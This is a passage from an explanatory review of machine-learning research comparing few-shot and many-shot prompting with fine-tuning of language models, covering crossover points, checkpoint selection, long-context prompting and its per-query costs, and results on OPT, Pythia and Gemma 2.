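Demonstrations in the prompt made T0 worse, so the best-performing prompt known for it contained none. Fine-tuning T0 on 20 to 70 examples beat that prompt by at least 5.5 points. Averaged across these tasks, T0's crossover point was therefore at most a few dozen examples. T0 is an unusual case, though, because it was trained to follow instructions without demonstrations.

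### The same model for both methods

Mosbach and colleagues avoided models like T0 for this reason. They used OPT, a family of openly available models similar to GPT-3, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They gave each model 16 examples, either in its prompt or as training data, and repeated every run with ten random samples. They fine-tuned for 40 epochs and kept the model's answer in words ("Yes" or "No"), much as PET does.

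The tasks were RTE, MNLI without its "neutral" pairs, and QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The in-domain tests measured accuracy on new examples from the same dataset, and the out-of-domain tests measured it on examples designed to defeat a shortcut. A model trained on RTE or MNLI can do well by answering "Yes" whenever two sentences share most of their words. The out-of-domain test for these tasks, HANS, contains pairs on which that rule fails, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

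Earlier work had suggested that prompting does better on such tests, but it had compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned models hundreds of times smaller. The OPT results show that such a difference in size can make the comparison misleading. On HANS, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored nine points higher than the 350-million-parameter model fine-tuned on RTE, but two points lower than the fine-tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model.

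With model size held equal, the gaps were as follows. A positive number means that fine-tuning scored higher, in percentage points:

| OPT size | RTE, in-domain | RTE, out-of-domain | MNLI, in-domain | MNLI, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +8 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +8 | +3 | +8 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +1 | +12 | −1 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 0 | +11 | −3 | +8 |
| 30 billion | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 |

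Mosbach and colleagues ran Welch's t-test on these gaps, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation among individual runs. They counted a gap as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. On RTE, fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting at every model size, and sometimes significantly better. On MNLI, prompting did better in-domain for models with at least 6.7 billion parameters.

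They conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting both in-domain and out-of-domain for the 30-billion-parameter model, but the table doesn't support this. In-domain, the two methods were about level on RTE, and prompting was six points ahead on MNLI. For the larger OPT models, 16 examples were roughly enough for fine-tuning to match prompting on RTE, but too few on MNLI.

Both methods failed on QQP. Always giving the more common answer scores 63.2%, and only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better. Prompting the largest model averaged 42.0%. We can't locate the crossover point from a tie between two failing methods, so Mosbach and colleagues concentrated on the other two tasks.

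They repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another open model family, in five sizes up to 12 billion parameters. On in-domain data, fine-tuning beat prompting by four to five points in the two smallest models and was within two points of it in the other three. On out-of-domain data, fine-tuning was ahead by five to eight points in three of the five models.

### Picking a checkpoint

A model's accuracy changes during training, so experimenters save copies, called checkpoints, and choose one. Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation data, using in-domain scores for the gaps in the table. When they chose by out-of-domain score, the 30-billion-parameter model's out-of-domain gap went from −2 to +6 on RTE and from 0 to +10 on MNLI. Its in-domain gap on MNLI widened from −6 to −10.

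Whether fine-tuning won out-of-domain at the largest size thus depended on the choice of checkpoint. Selecting a checkpoint also favours fine-tuning in general, because the prompted runs used one fixed wording and had nothing similar to select from. Someone with only 16 labelled examples could not select a checkpoint this way, so for them the near-ties on RTE might well become small wins for prompting. Taking the last checkpoint usually gave poor out-of-domain scores on MNLI.

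Mosbach and colleagues acknowledged that this was unrealistic and tested how much evaluation data is needed to choose a checkpoint. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter OPT on three different samples of 128 examples and tracked its out-of-domain accuracy through training. Accuracy on 50 randomly chosen test examples correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the whole test set, so 50 were enough to pick a good checkpoint.

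Fifty examples are enough to choose a checkpoint only because the checkpoints differed so much. At a true accuracy of 70%, a score on 50 examples has a standard error of about 6.5 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a checkpoint that relies on the shortcut from one that doesn't, but not to distinguish 70% from 73%. Training on 16 examples and choosing with 50 also takes 66 examples in total, and the 50 must come from the harder test, which a tester may not have in advance.

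A fair comparison would need a prompt that could use all 66 examples, but they would not fit in OPT's context window. That window was the same size as GPT-3's, and 32 RTE examples are already too long for it. The larger models kept improving when fine-tuned on up to 128 examples, but Mosbach and colleagues had no prompted score to compare with those results.

### Was OPT a fair representative?

OPT was also weak at learning from its prompt. Lee and colleagues tested it on the 11 datasets that Liu and colleagues had used, with as many demonstrations as GPT-3 had been given. The 30-billion-parameter OPT averaged 54.5% and the 66-billion-parameter version 56.5%, both below the 57.2% that the smallest GPT-3 model in the T-Few comparison scored. Different prompts and scoring rules may explain part of the difference. Still, fine-tuning looks better when the model it is tested on gains little from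 demonstrations, as was the case with RoBERTa-large in 2020.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters. It uses invented languages, in which a grammar generates strings of symbols, so that the task could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a valid string than to an invalid one. Each invalid string is a single edit away from a valid one, and guessing would score 0.5.

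After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Scores from prompting varied far more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages by family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. OPT averaged 0.64 and Pythia 0.61, so Mosbach and colleagues had picked two of the weaker families. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In most of the other models, fine-tuning was clearly ahead, and its lead grew with the number of examples. The two methods did equally well on languages with slightly altered grammars.

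Ghosh and colleagues also repeated the MNLI test on newer models. Fine-tuning again overtook prompting as examples increased, and it generalised better out-of-domain, as Mosbach and colleagues had found. However, Ghosh and colleagues, too, picked the best epoch of each fine-tuning run, and they didn't search over learning rates. They attribute some earlier results that favoured prompting to poor fine-tuning, which in one case lasted only a single epoch.

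Prompting has done better in other recent comparisons. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000, although fine-tuning kept improving with more data and prompting did not. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) studied open-ended requests instead of classification and found that prompting can be a workable alternative to fine-tuning when data is scarce. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) combines the two methods by training a model on prompts that contain demonstrations.

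## Crossover points counted on eight text-classification tasks

Mosbach and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on 16 examples, which can show which method is ahead at that size but not where the lead changes. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2025), first posted in 2024 and later revised with newer models, tracks scores from a handful of labelled examples up to whole datasets. Its main result is that a small fine-tuned model needs about 100 labelled examples to match a general model that is only prompted, though the individual counts range from ten to 9,000.

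### Models, tasks and repeats

The fine-tuned models were the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with roughly 110 and 125 million parameters. In the revised study, the prompted models were Flan-T5 base (about 250 million parameters), Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

Four of the eight datasets have two classes: SST2 (film reviews), MRPC (sentence pairs), BoolQ (yes/no questions) and CoLA (grammatical or ungrammatical sentences). The others have more classes: AG News has four news topics, TREC has six question types, SNIPS has seven intents for voice-assistant requests, and DBpedia has 14 categories of encyclopedia entries.

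Pecher and colleagues started with one label per class and increased the training size exponentially. They ran each fine-tuning experiment 100 times and most of the prompting experiments 20 times, each time with a new split of the data, a new sample of labels and a new training order. The prompts held as many demonstrations as the context window allowed, and when extra demonstrations lowered the score, they kept the best earlier one. Their prompting scores are therefore close to P(N), the best prompting score.

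The score was macro F1. For one class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it gives that label) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro F1 averages these scores over the classes with equal weight, so a model can't do well by always giving the most common answer.

### Two thresholds

The first threshold is the crossover point, where the average fine-tuned score F(N) passes P(N). The second, the reliable crossover point, also counts the variation between runs. If s_F(N) and s_P(N) are the standard deviations between repeats, it is the smallest N at which

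F(N) − s_F(N) > P(N) + s_P(N).

Suppose fine-tuning averages 85 with a standard deviation of 4, and prompting averages 82 with a standard deviation of 2. Fine-tuning has passed the first threshold because its average is higher. It has not passed the second, because its average minus one standard deviation (81) is below prompting's average plus one standard deviation (84). If more labels raise fine-tuning's average to 88 and lower its standard deviation to 2, it passes the second threshold too, because 86 is above 84.

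The second threshold, the reliable crossover point, matters to someone who will train once and prompt once. At the crossover point, a single fine-tuned model has about an even chance of beating a single prompt. At the reliable crossover point, the chance is between 84% and 92%, if the two scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution. The second threshold isn't a significance test. If scores have a standard deviation of 4, their average over 100 repeats has a standard error of only 0.4, so a three-point lead in the averages is very unlikely to be luck.

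### From 250 labels to 9,000

In the revised study, fine-tuning overtook in-context learning at these points:

| Dataset | Classes | Crossover point | Reliable crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 250 | 600 |
| AG News | 4 | 300 | 800 |
| SST2 | 2 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 5,000 | not reached |

All four are well above 100. The headline averages over many pairings of models, and some of the prompted models were easy to beat. The earlier version of the study, which used ChatGPT and had no Llama 3, shows this best. These are its counts for RoBERTa against in-context learning in three groups of models, with the crossover point first and the reliable one second:

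| Dataset | Flan-T5 | Mistral and Zephyr | Llama 2 and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 100 / 225 | 75 / 175 | 5,500 / 8,000 |
| MRPC | 250 / 400 | 225 / 400 | 225 / 400 |
| CoLA | 75 / 150 | 800 / not reached | 250 / 1,500 |
| BoolQ | 1,750 / 4,000 | 1,000 / 3,000 | 6,000 / not reached |
| AG News | 350 / 1,100 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| TREC | 55 / 75 | 50 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| SNIPS | 20 / 40 | 40 / 50 | 35 / 50 |
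| DBpedia | 10 / 10 | 70 / 100 | 50 / 100 |

Half of these 24 crossover points are at 75 labels or fewer, but a few are in the thousands, which raises the mean to about 710. A single figure like 100 is little help to someone who doesn't know which kind of task they have.

Some of the small counts mean very little. On DBpedia, Flan-T5 gave every entry the same category when its prompt included demonstrations, so RoBERTa needed only ten labels to beat it. TREC's crossover point was at most 55 in the earlier version and 250 in the revised one, probably in part because the newer prompted models were better.

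Larger prompted models were sometimes easier to beat. On AG News in the revised study, RoBERTa needed 50 labels to pass the largest models, 100 to pass Mistral and Zephyr, and 300 to pass Flan-T5, the smallest. Google had trained Flan-T5 on a large collection of labelled tasks that includes AG News, so it had a head start much like T0's.

Allowing for variation in scores typically doubled or tripled the number of labels fine-tuning needed to beat prompting. The largest increase was on BoolQ, where BERT beat Mistral and Zephyr on average with 500 labels but needed 8,000 to beat them reliably. Most of the variation came from in-context learning and from fine-tuning on very few labels. Fine-tuned scores usually varied less as the data grew, but on the two-class tasks they still varied considerably when the models trained on every available label.

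### Why some tasks need so many labels

A simple learning curve accounts for much of the spread. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, compared small prompted GPT models with conventional models, such as boosted decision trees, on 18 tables of business data. The error of a trained model fell with the number of labels roughly as

error(N) = aN^(−b) + c,

where c is the error that remains however much data the model gets. If the prompted model's error is e, the curves cross at

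N* = (a / (e − c))^(1/b).

Suppose a fine-tuned model's error after training on N labels is aN^(−b) + c, and it matches a prompt with error e at N* labels. Ding found b to be about 0.5, which makes N* proportional to 1/(e − c)². If a = 1 and c = 0.05, fine-tuning matches a prompt with 15% error at 100 labels, one with 7% error at 2,500, and one with 6% error at 10,000. It never matches a prompt with an error of 5% or less. Text classifiers needn't follow this curve exactly, but any curve that flattens out will show the same pattern.

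The crossover can therefore come late for two reasons. The prompt may already score close to the best that training can reach, as probably happened on SST2. Pre-training data contains many opinions about films, and the labels "positive" and "negative" need no explanation. Alternatively, the small model may need many examples before it does well on the task. BoolQ requires reading a passage and drawing a conclusion from it, and BERT stayed behind most of the other methods there even with the full dataset. MRPC also has two classes, but its crossover points are only 225 to 250, perhaps because the prompts did poorly on it, as they did for Su and colleagues.

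Prompting gets harder with more classes because the prompt has to convey where each boundary lies, and the demonstrations for all the classes share one context window. Each label also gives a trained model more information, 1 bit with two equally common classes and 2.6 bits with six. That difference is far too small to explain the gap between 250 labels on TREC and 9,000 on SST2, so how well prompting does on each task probably matters more.

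The effect of the number of classes can't be separated from the effect of the type of task in these eight datasets. All four tasks with more than two classes involve classifying text by topic, question type or intent, which a few words often reveal, and none of the two-class tasks is of this kind.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compares Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every answer option, with the methods used in published papers on 46 test sets. Given a prompt but no labelled examples, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on five of the six test sets with two possible labels and on none of the five with more than 300. However, most of its wins were over methods that had not trained on human labels for the task. Jev matched only four of the 38 methods that had trained on their paper's own labelled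 data.

Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls mainly to rules that the annotators followed but the label names don't state. In one hate-speech dataset, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Going by the literal name, Jev applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. A model trained on the labels can learn such a rule even if nobody writes it down. But when Šuppa and Kopčan added these rules to the prompts, scores rose by only 2.5 points on average, so the rules may explain less than the count of 18 suggests.

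### How the recipe moves the count

Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned the standard way, with a new classifier layer on top of the model, for at most ten epochs. With 40 labels in batches of four, that is at most 100 training steps, a tenth as many as T-Few took. The small models may have needed more training, and Le Scao and Rush had found that having the model answer in words instead of through a new layer can save hundreds of labels. With a better fine-tuning method, many of the crossover points would probably have come at fewer labels.

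The prompts could also have been better. Pecher and colleagues wrote one prompt format for Mistral-7B and used it for every model, and they chose demonstrations at random when the labels didn't all fit. Su and colleagues had gained eight points on HellaSwag by retrieving demonstrations similar to each question. Better prompts would raise the crossover points, but nobody has measured which effect is larger on these eight tasks.

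Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Feature-Adaptive and Data-Scalable In-Context Learning*, tested a method that falls between prompting and fine-tuning. Their method, FADS-ICL, leaves the language model's weights alone and works as follows:

1. Put one demonstration per class in the prompt.
2. Run the model on each remaining labelled example after that prompt, and save the vector that its last layer produces.
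3. Train a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to predict the label from the vector.
4. Process each test question in the same way and let the classifier answer.

They compared it with full fine-tuning and LoRA on GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters) and averaged accuracy over ten datasets. Example counts are per class, so 32 means 64 labeled examples for a two-class task and 448 for DBpedia.

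| Method | Trained parameters | 32 per class | 64 per class | 128 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADS-ICL | 2,600 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.8 billion | 74.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| LoRA | 1.5 million | 71.4 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

Full fine-tuning scored seven to eight points below FADS-ICL at 32 and 64 examples per class, and three below at 128. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't suit small datasets, but FADS-ICL also trains on the labels. Ordinary prompting of the same model averaged 62.2, even with 128 examples per class to draw on. Full fine-tuning had already passed that score at 32 per class.

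Instability accounts for much of LoRA's low average. On SST2, its accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 93.8% over five runs that differed only in the random seed, so a single run could have been very misleading. On a dataset of customer reviews, its accuracy was close to chance.

Training such a small classifier also worked in *Improving text classification* (Buckmann and Hill, 2025). On 17 tasks with two to four classes, logistic regression trained on a small model's vectors with just dozens of labels per class often matched a large prompted model. In Li and colleagues' tests, the classifier's advantage over prompting shrank as the language model grew. With 128 examples per class available, FADS-ICL beat ordinary prompting by 22.7 points on GPT-2 Large and by 1.2 points on Llama 2 70B.

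### A small model's score and a large model's ability

These counts help in deciding whether to label some data and train a cheap classifier or to prompt a general model. An evaluator can't use them to find hidden abilities in the general model, because the fine-tuned model is a different one. If RoBERTa overtakes GPT-4o mini after 300 labels, that shows RoBERTa has learned the task. GPT-4o mini might do better after the same training, or it might already be doing its best with the prompt, and RoBERTa's score is consistent with both possibilities.

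The evaluator learns just as little when the small model fails. GPT-2 Large scored 55.4% on RTE after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 128 examples per class, barely better than guessing. Llama 2 70B scored 85.5% on the same task with demonstrations in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

The few results from training larger models suggest that these models could have much lower crossover points. Pecher and colleagues also fine-tuned Flan-T5, which reached a high score on SST2 with as few as ten labels. BERT and RoBERTa needed 13,000 to 16,000 labels to overtake it, although Flan-T5 had an advantage because its earlier training on labelled tasks included SST2. Šuppa and Kopčan gave the same 500 labels to small encoders such as RoBERTa and to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The encoders closed a median of 59% of the gap between Jev's prompted score and the score of the original paper's method,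 while Qwen, trained with LoRA, closed 97%. Neither study reports how many labels a large model needs to overtake its own best prompt, but later experiments on Gemma 2 measured this directly.

All eight datasets have a fixed list of answers. Many dangerous-capability evaluations instead require planning or free-text answers, and Pecher and colleagues recommend general models for those tasks. These evaluations also rarely have thousands of worked examples to train on.

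## Prompts that hold hundreds or thousands of examples

The 2,048-token windows of early models typically held 5 to 100 examples, according to *Structured Prompting* (2022). This small number was a serious handicap on tasks with many labels. Clinic-150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, has 151 labels and averages about 22 tokens per example, so a 2,048-token window holds about 91 examples, too few to show every label once. Fine-tuning doesn't limit the number of examples in this way. By 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept two million tokens, and whole training sets began to fit in a prompt.

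### From ten examples to two thousand

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested how much the extra room for examples raises scores on five classification datasets and on SAMSum, which asks for summaries of text-message conversations. They used Mistral-7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original, with a 4,096-token window, and two that other developers had trained further to read 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. They drew the examples at random, averaged the results over ten draws, and restricted the models to valid labels.

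The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, that two of the Llama-2 versions reached with any number of examples. The last column gives the number of examples at which the 80K version first reached 95% of its best score.

| Dataset | Labels | 4K window | 80K window | Examples for 95% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC: question types | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 75 |
| TREC-fine: narrower question types | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 500 |
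| NLU: requests to an assistant | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 500 |
| Banking-77: bank customers' questions | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 750 |
| Clinic-150: requests on many subjects | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the 80K version's accuracy by 36.8 points on average. Ten examples can show at most ten labels, so part of this gain must come from showing the remaining labels. When Bertsch and colleagues removed half the labels from Banking-77 and Clinic-150, the models needed fewer examples to get close to their best scores. On the datasets with fewer labels, the same change sometimes had the opposite effect, so the number of labels is not the whole explanation.

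Summaries improved as well, up to at least 250 examples. A SAMSum example takes about 168 tokens, so far fewer fit.

### The same examples as training data

Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B on varying amounts of the same data, both fully and with LoRA. Prompting generally beat LoRA when examples were few. On most datasets, LoRA never passed the best many-shot prompt, even when trained on more examples than the prompt could hold. Full fine-tuning reached the highest score on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the context window. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples. If that dataset has a crossover point, it lies beyond the roughly 2,000 examples in the longest prompts.

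Bertsch and colleagues measured each fine-tuned model on the test questions after every epoch and kept the best of 30 checkpoints, which somewhat inflates the fine-tuned scores. But fine-tuning also had a handicap, because the models answered through a new classifier layer instead of in words, which usually takes more training data. Each label's weights in the new layer started as a copy of the model's existing weights for the label's first token, so two NLU labels, "general praise" and "general negate", would have started out identical until training separated them. The LoRA settings also came from trials on Banking-77 alone. A better fine-tuning setup might well produce a crossover on Clinic-150, and Bertsch and colleagues suggest that T-Few could narrow the gap.

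The result did hold for a newer model under much the same recipe. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, gave Llama-3.1-8B about 90,000 tokens of examples, either as one fixed prompt or as training data for LoRA. They then trained LoRA on each full training set, which holds between 5,452 and 19,286 examples. Accuracy is in per cent:

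| Dataset | Examples in prompt | Prompt | LoRA, same examples | LoRA, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 3,150 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| TREC-fine | 3,000 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| NLU | 3,450 | 89 | 82 | 87 |
| Banking-77 | 2,400 | 91 | 81 | 91 |
| Clinic-150 | 3,000 | 92 | 74 | 89 |

Each dataset had only 250 test questions, so gaps of a point or two may be chance, but the 18-point gap on Clinic-150 is too large for that. LoRA trained on all 15,250 Clinic-150 examples still did no better than a prompt with 3,000. On TREC, which has only six labels, fine-tuning needed far fewer examples to match prompting. With Llama-2 and 1,050 examples, LoRA scored 95% and the prompt scored 93%.

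Many-shot prompting has also worked well outside classification. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemini 1.5 on classification and text generation, and found that scores kept rising past the usual few-shot range. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary, many-shot prompting was comparable to fine-tuning on translation. Translation has no list of labels to learn, so the classifier layer can't explain the Gemini result.

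### Attention as a search for similar examples

A long prompt might help because the model combines all the examples into a better rule for the task, or because it finds the few examples most like the question and follows their labels. Bertsch and colleagues argue for the second explanation, which they tested by cutting connections between examples.

Normally every token can attend to everything before it. One experiment divided 500 Banking-77 examples into ten blocks of 50 and let each block attend only to itself and a few others. The test question could still attend to all 500. If the model had to build up a rule across the whole prompt, this restriction should have greatly reduced its accuracy.

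| What each block can attend to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything before it | 80.0% |
| Itself | 18.7% |
| Itself and the previous block | 51.2% |
| Itself and the first block | 62.2% |
| Itself, the first block and the previous block | 75.1% |
| Itself, the first block and the two previous blocks | 77.5% |

The first block matters because language models tend to put spare attention on the opening tokens of a text and work badly without them. With that block and two neighbouring blocks available, the model kept 97% of its accuracy.

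This is good evidence that examples don't need direct links across the whole prompt. The model could still be building a rule from all of them, because information can pass from block to block as it moves up through the network's layers. But other results also fit the idea of a search. When Bertsch and colleagues put the test questions in the prompt with their answers, the long-context versions of Llama-2 gave the right label about 98% of the time. Grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples, which suggests that an example is more useful when its neighbours have different labels.

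If attention finds the relevant examples within the prompt, choosing examples in advance should matter less as the prompt grows. Bertsch and colleagues compared random examples with ones retrieved for each question by BM25, a standard search method based on shared words. On Banking-77, retrieval led by 51.5 points with one example in the prompt and by 4.9 points with 1,500. Part of that remaining lead comes from extra data, because the search covered the whole training set of 10,003 examples. When Xiao and colleagues searched only the examples already in their fixed prompt, retrieval and the fixed prompt both averaged 91%. Su and colleagues had gained much more from retrieval with far shorter prompts.

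*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports a similar finding for Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. Four methods of choosing examples, by similarity, variety or difficulty, significantly beat a random choice in only 18 of 216 comparisons. Having the model write new examples helped more. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 3,000 for each task and the experimenters kept the better half, which raised its average score from 57.4% to 60.1%. The best prompt built from N labelled examples may therefore also include many written by the model, though these could also be used for fine-tuning.

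### When more examples lower the score

Stronger models gained less from very long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 Clinic-150 examples. Accuracy rose at first but levelled off early. They did not restrict these two models to valid labels, and part of the gain came from the models inventing fewer labels. Listing the valid labels in the prompt might have achieved some of this without any examples. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, but the pattern makes sense if a strong model can already identify what a customer wants and mainly needs the category names.

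Tasks that require working out a rule are harder to improve this way, since a similar example doesn't supply the answer. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models by showing them between 4 and 2,048 inputs to a short computer program, with their outputs, and asking for the output of a new input. For most models, accuracy stopped rising at or before 256 examples.

Yan and colleagues checked whether the models were failing to find the useful examples. Starting from 16 examples, they lengthened the prompt either by repeating one many times, which buries the other 15, or by repeating all 16 equally. The models did no better when all 16 were easy to find. Adding new examples worked better than repeating old ones, but the advantage shrank beyond 512 examples. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models can find the information but become distracted when they have to combine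 too much of it. They also point out that extra examples failed to help on many of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks.

A longer prompt can lower accuracy even when it contains no distracting text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that scores fell as the input grew in tests on five models and four tasks, even though the models could retrieve everything relevant and all distracting text had been removed. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), lengthening a prompt of good worked examples first raised accuracy, then lowered it below that of a prompt with no examples.

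The point at which scores turn down varies enormously:

- About 50 examples for Gemini 2.0 models on algebra problems, with little gain after the first ten, in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025).
- About 900 for a sharp drop in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*.
- About a quarter of the context window in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*. The experimenters repeated examples once a dataset ran out, so some of this decline comes from length with no new information.

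*The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) adds that the best number differs between models even on one task, classifying software requirements.

The effect of adding examples also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used up to 128 examples with full worked solutions. On mathematics, reasoning models improved as examples were added, while models without a separate reasoning stage were erratic and often got worse. Qwen3-14B's score on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning became 24% shorter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples.

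Retrieving the most similar questions as examples helps on classification but lowered scores on these reasoning problems, because problems that look alike can need different methods. The order of the examples matters less on classification as their number grows, but here it mattered more, so the score from a single many-shot prompt is a poor estimate of what prompting can achieve on a reasoning task.

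Much newer models still have trouble with long inputs. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, among them GPT 5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Six of the 12 tasks involve learning a pattern from many observations, such as how a particular chess player moves or how markets respond to social media posts. More observations should make these tasks easier, but in the models tracked from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, scores sometimes rose at moderate lengths and then fell. At 512,000 tokens, many of the leading models barely beat simple guessing rules, although they were almost perfect at recalling facts from the same amount of text. Market data may contain little pattern, which would explain a low score but not one that falls as the input grows.

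In one failure, GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, inferred from two examples that the answer was the last number in the input. It applied that rule without using the remaining examples and got the question wrong.

Since a prompt can leave examples out, these declines don't lower P(N), the best prompting score. They make P(N) level off while F(N), the fine-tuned score, may still be rising. But an experimenter who fills the context window and tests no shorter prompts will underestimate P(N) and find a crossover point that is too low.

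### What a thousand examples cost per query

A Banking-77 example averages 27.4 tokens, and a question without its label is slightly shorter. With 1,000 examples in the prompt, the number of tokens the model processes for each query is roughly

prompted: 1,000 × 27.4 + 27 ≈ 27,400

fine-tuned: 27

The prompted model processes about a thousand times as many tokens as the fine-tuned model. If it stores the examples' keys and values, it processes only the 27 new tokens for each later question, though each of these must still attend to the 27,400 stored ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, Xiao and colleagues put the stored keys and values at 3.7 gigabytes for 30,000 tokens, compared with 0.01 gigabytes for a LoRA file. With retrieval, every question gets a different prompt, so the keys and values can't be reused this simply.

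With 90,000 tokens of examples on one graphics processor, they measured 0.4 queries a second for retrieval without storage, 6.8 for a stored fixed prompt and 8.9 for the fine-tuned model. Preparing the prompt took 13 seconds, and training took more than 40 minutes. The stored prompt costs an extra 1/6.8 − 1/8.9 ≈ 0.035 seconds per query, so the time spent on training pays for itself only after

(2,400 − 13) / 0.035 ≈ 68,000 queries.

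An evaluator with a few hundred test questions will never get there, so for short examples computing cost is no reason to prefer fine-tuning.

A thousand long examples may not fit in a prompt. Chung and colleagues found that a worked geometry solution can be about 820 tokens long, roughly 30 times the length of a Banking-77 example. A thousand such solutions would take 820,000 tokens, more than six times Llama 3.1's context window, while fine-tuning can process them a few at a time.

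## Gemma 2 models given 3 to 150 examples

A few dozen worked examples now fit easily into a prompt, so with a small dataset the choice between prompting and fine-tuning depends on how much a model gains from each example. Jörg Bornschein and colleagues measured this in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* with Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They prompted and fine-tuned the same three models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

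The main tests used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that were difficult for the best language models of 2022. One task is to close a string of brackets correctly, and another is to decide whether a list of walking directions leads back to the starting point. Most tasks have 250 examples. Bornschein and colleagues kept 100 for the final score and used 3, 5, 10, 30, 100 or all 150 of the rest for prompting or training. They ran each experiment five times with different random seeds.

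### The lead changes between 30 and 150 examples

The table gives average accuracy over the 23 tasks, in per cent:

| Gemma 2 size | Prompting, 30 examples | Fine-tuning, 30 examples | Prompting, 150 examples | Fine-tuning, 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37.2 | 27.3 | 37.6 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion | 57.1 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 69.7 |
| 27 billion | 64.6 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 72.6 |

Prompting scored higher than fine-tuning at every model size with 30 examples, but lower at every size with 150. The extra examples raised the fine-tuned scores by 10 to 23 points. The prompted scores hardly changed, and their small drops are well within the margin of error of about two points. Each prompted score is the best from a range of prompts with 1 to 100 demonstrations, so overlong prompts can't explain the lack of improvement.

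Bornschein and colleagues don't calculate crossover points, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The calculation that follows is not theirs. It assumes that the gap between the methods changes steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples, so that going from 30 to 60 examples changes it as much as going from 60 to 120. If prompting leads by a points at 30 examples and fine-tuning leads by b points at 150, the crossover point is

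N* = 30 × 5^(a/(a + b)).

For the smallest model a is 9.9 and b is 13.1, which gives 30 × 5^0.43, or about 60.

| Gemma 2 size | Prompting's lead at 30 | Fine-tuning's lead at 150 | Estimated crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 9.9 | 13.1 | 60 |
| 9 billion | 4.3 | 13.1 | 45 |
| 27 billion | 2.0 | 8.4 | 41 |

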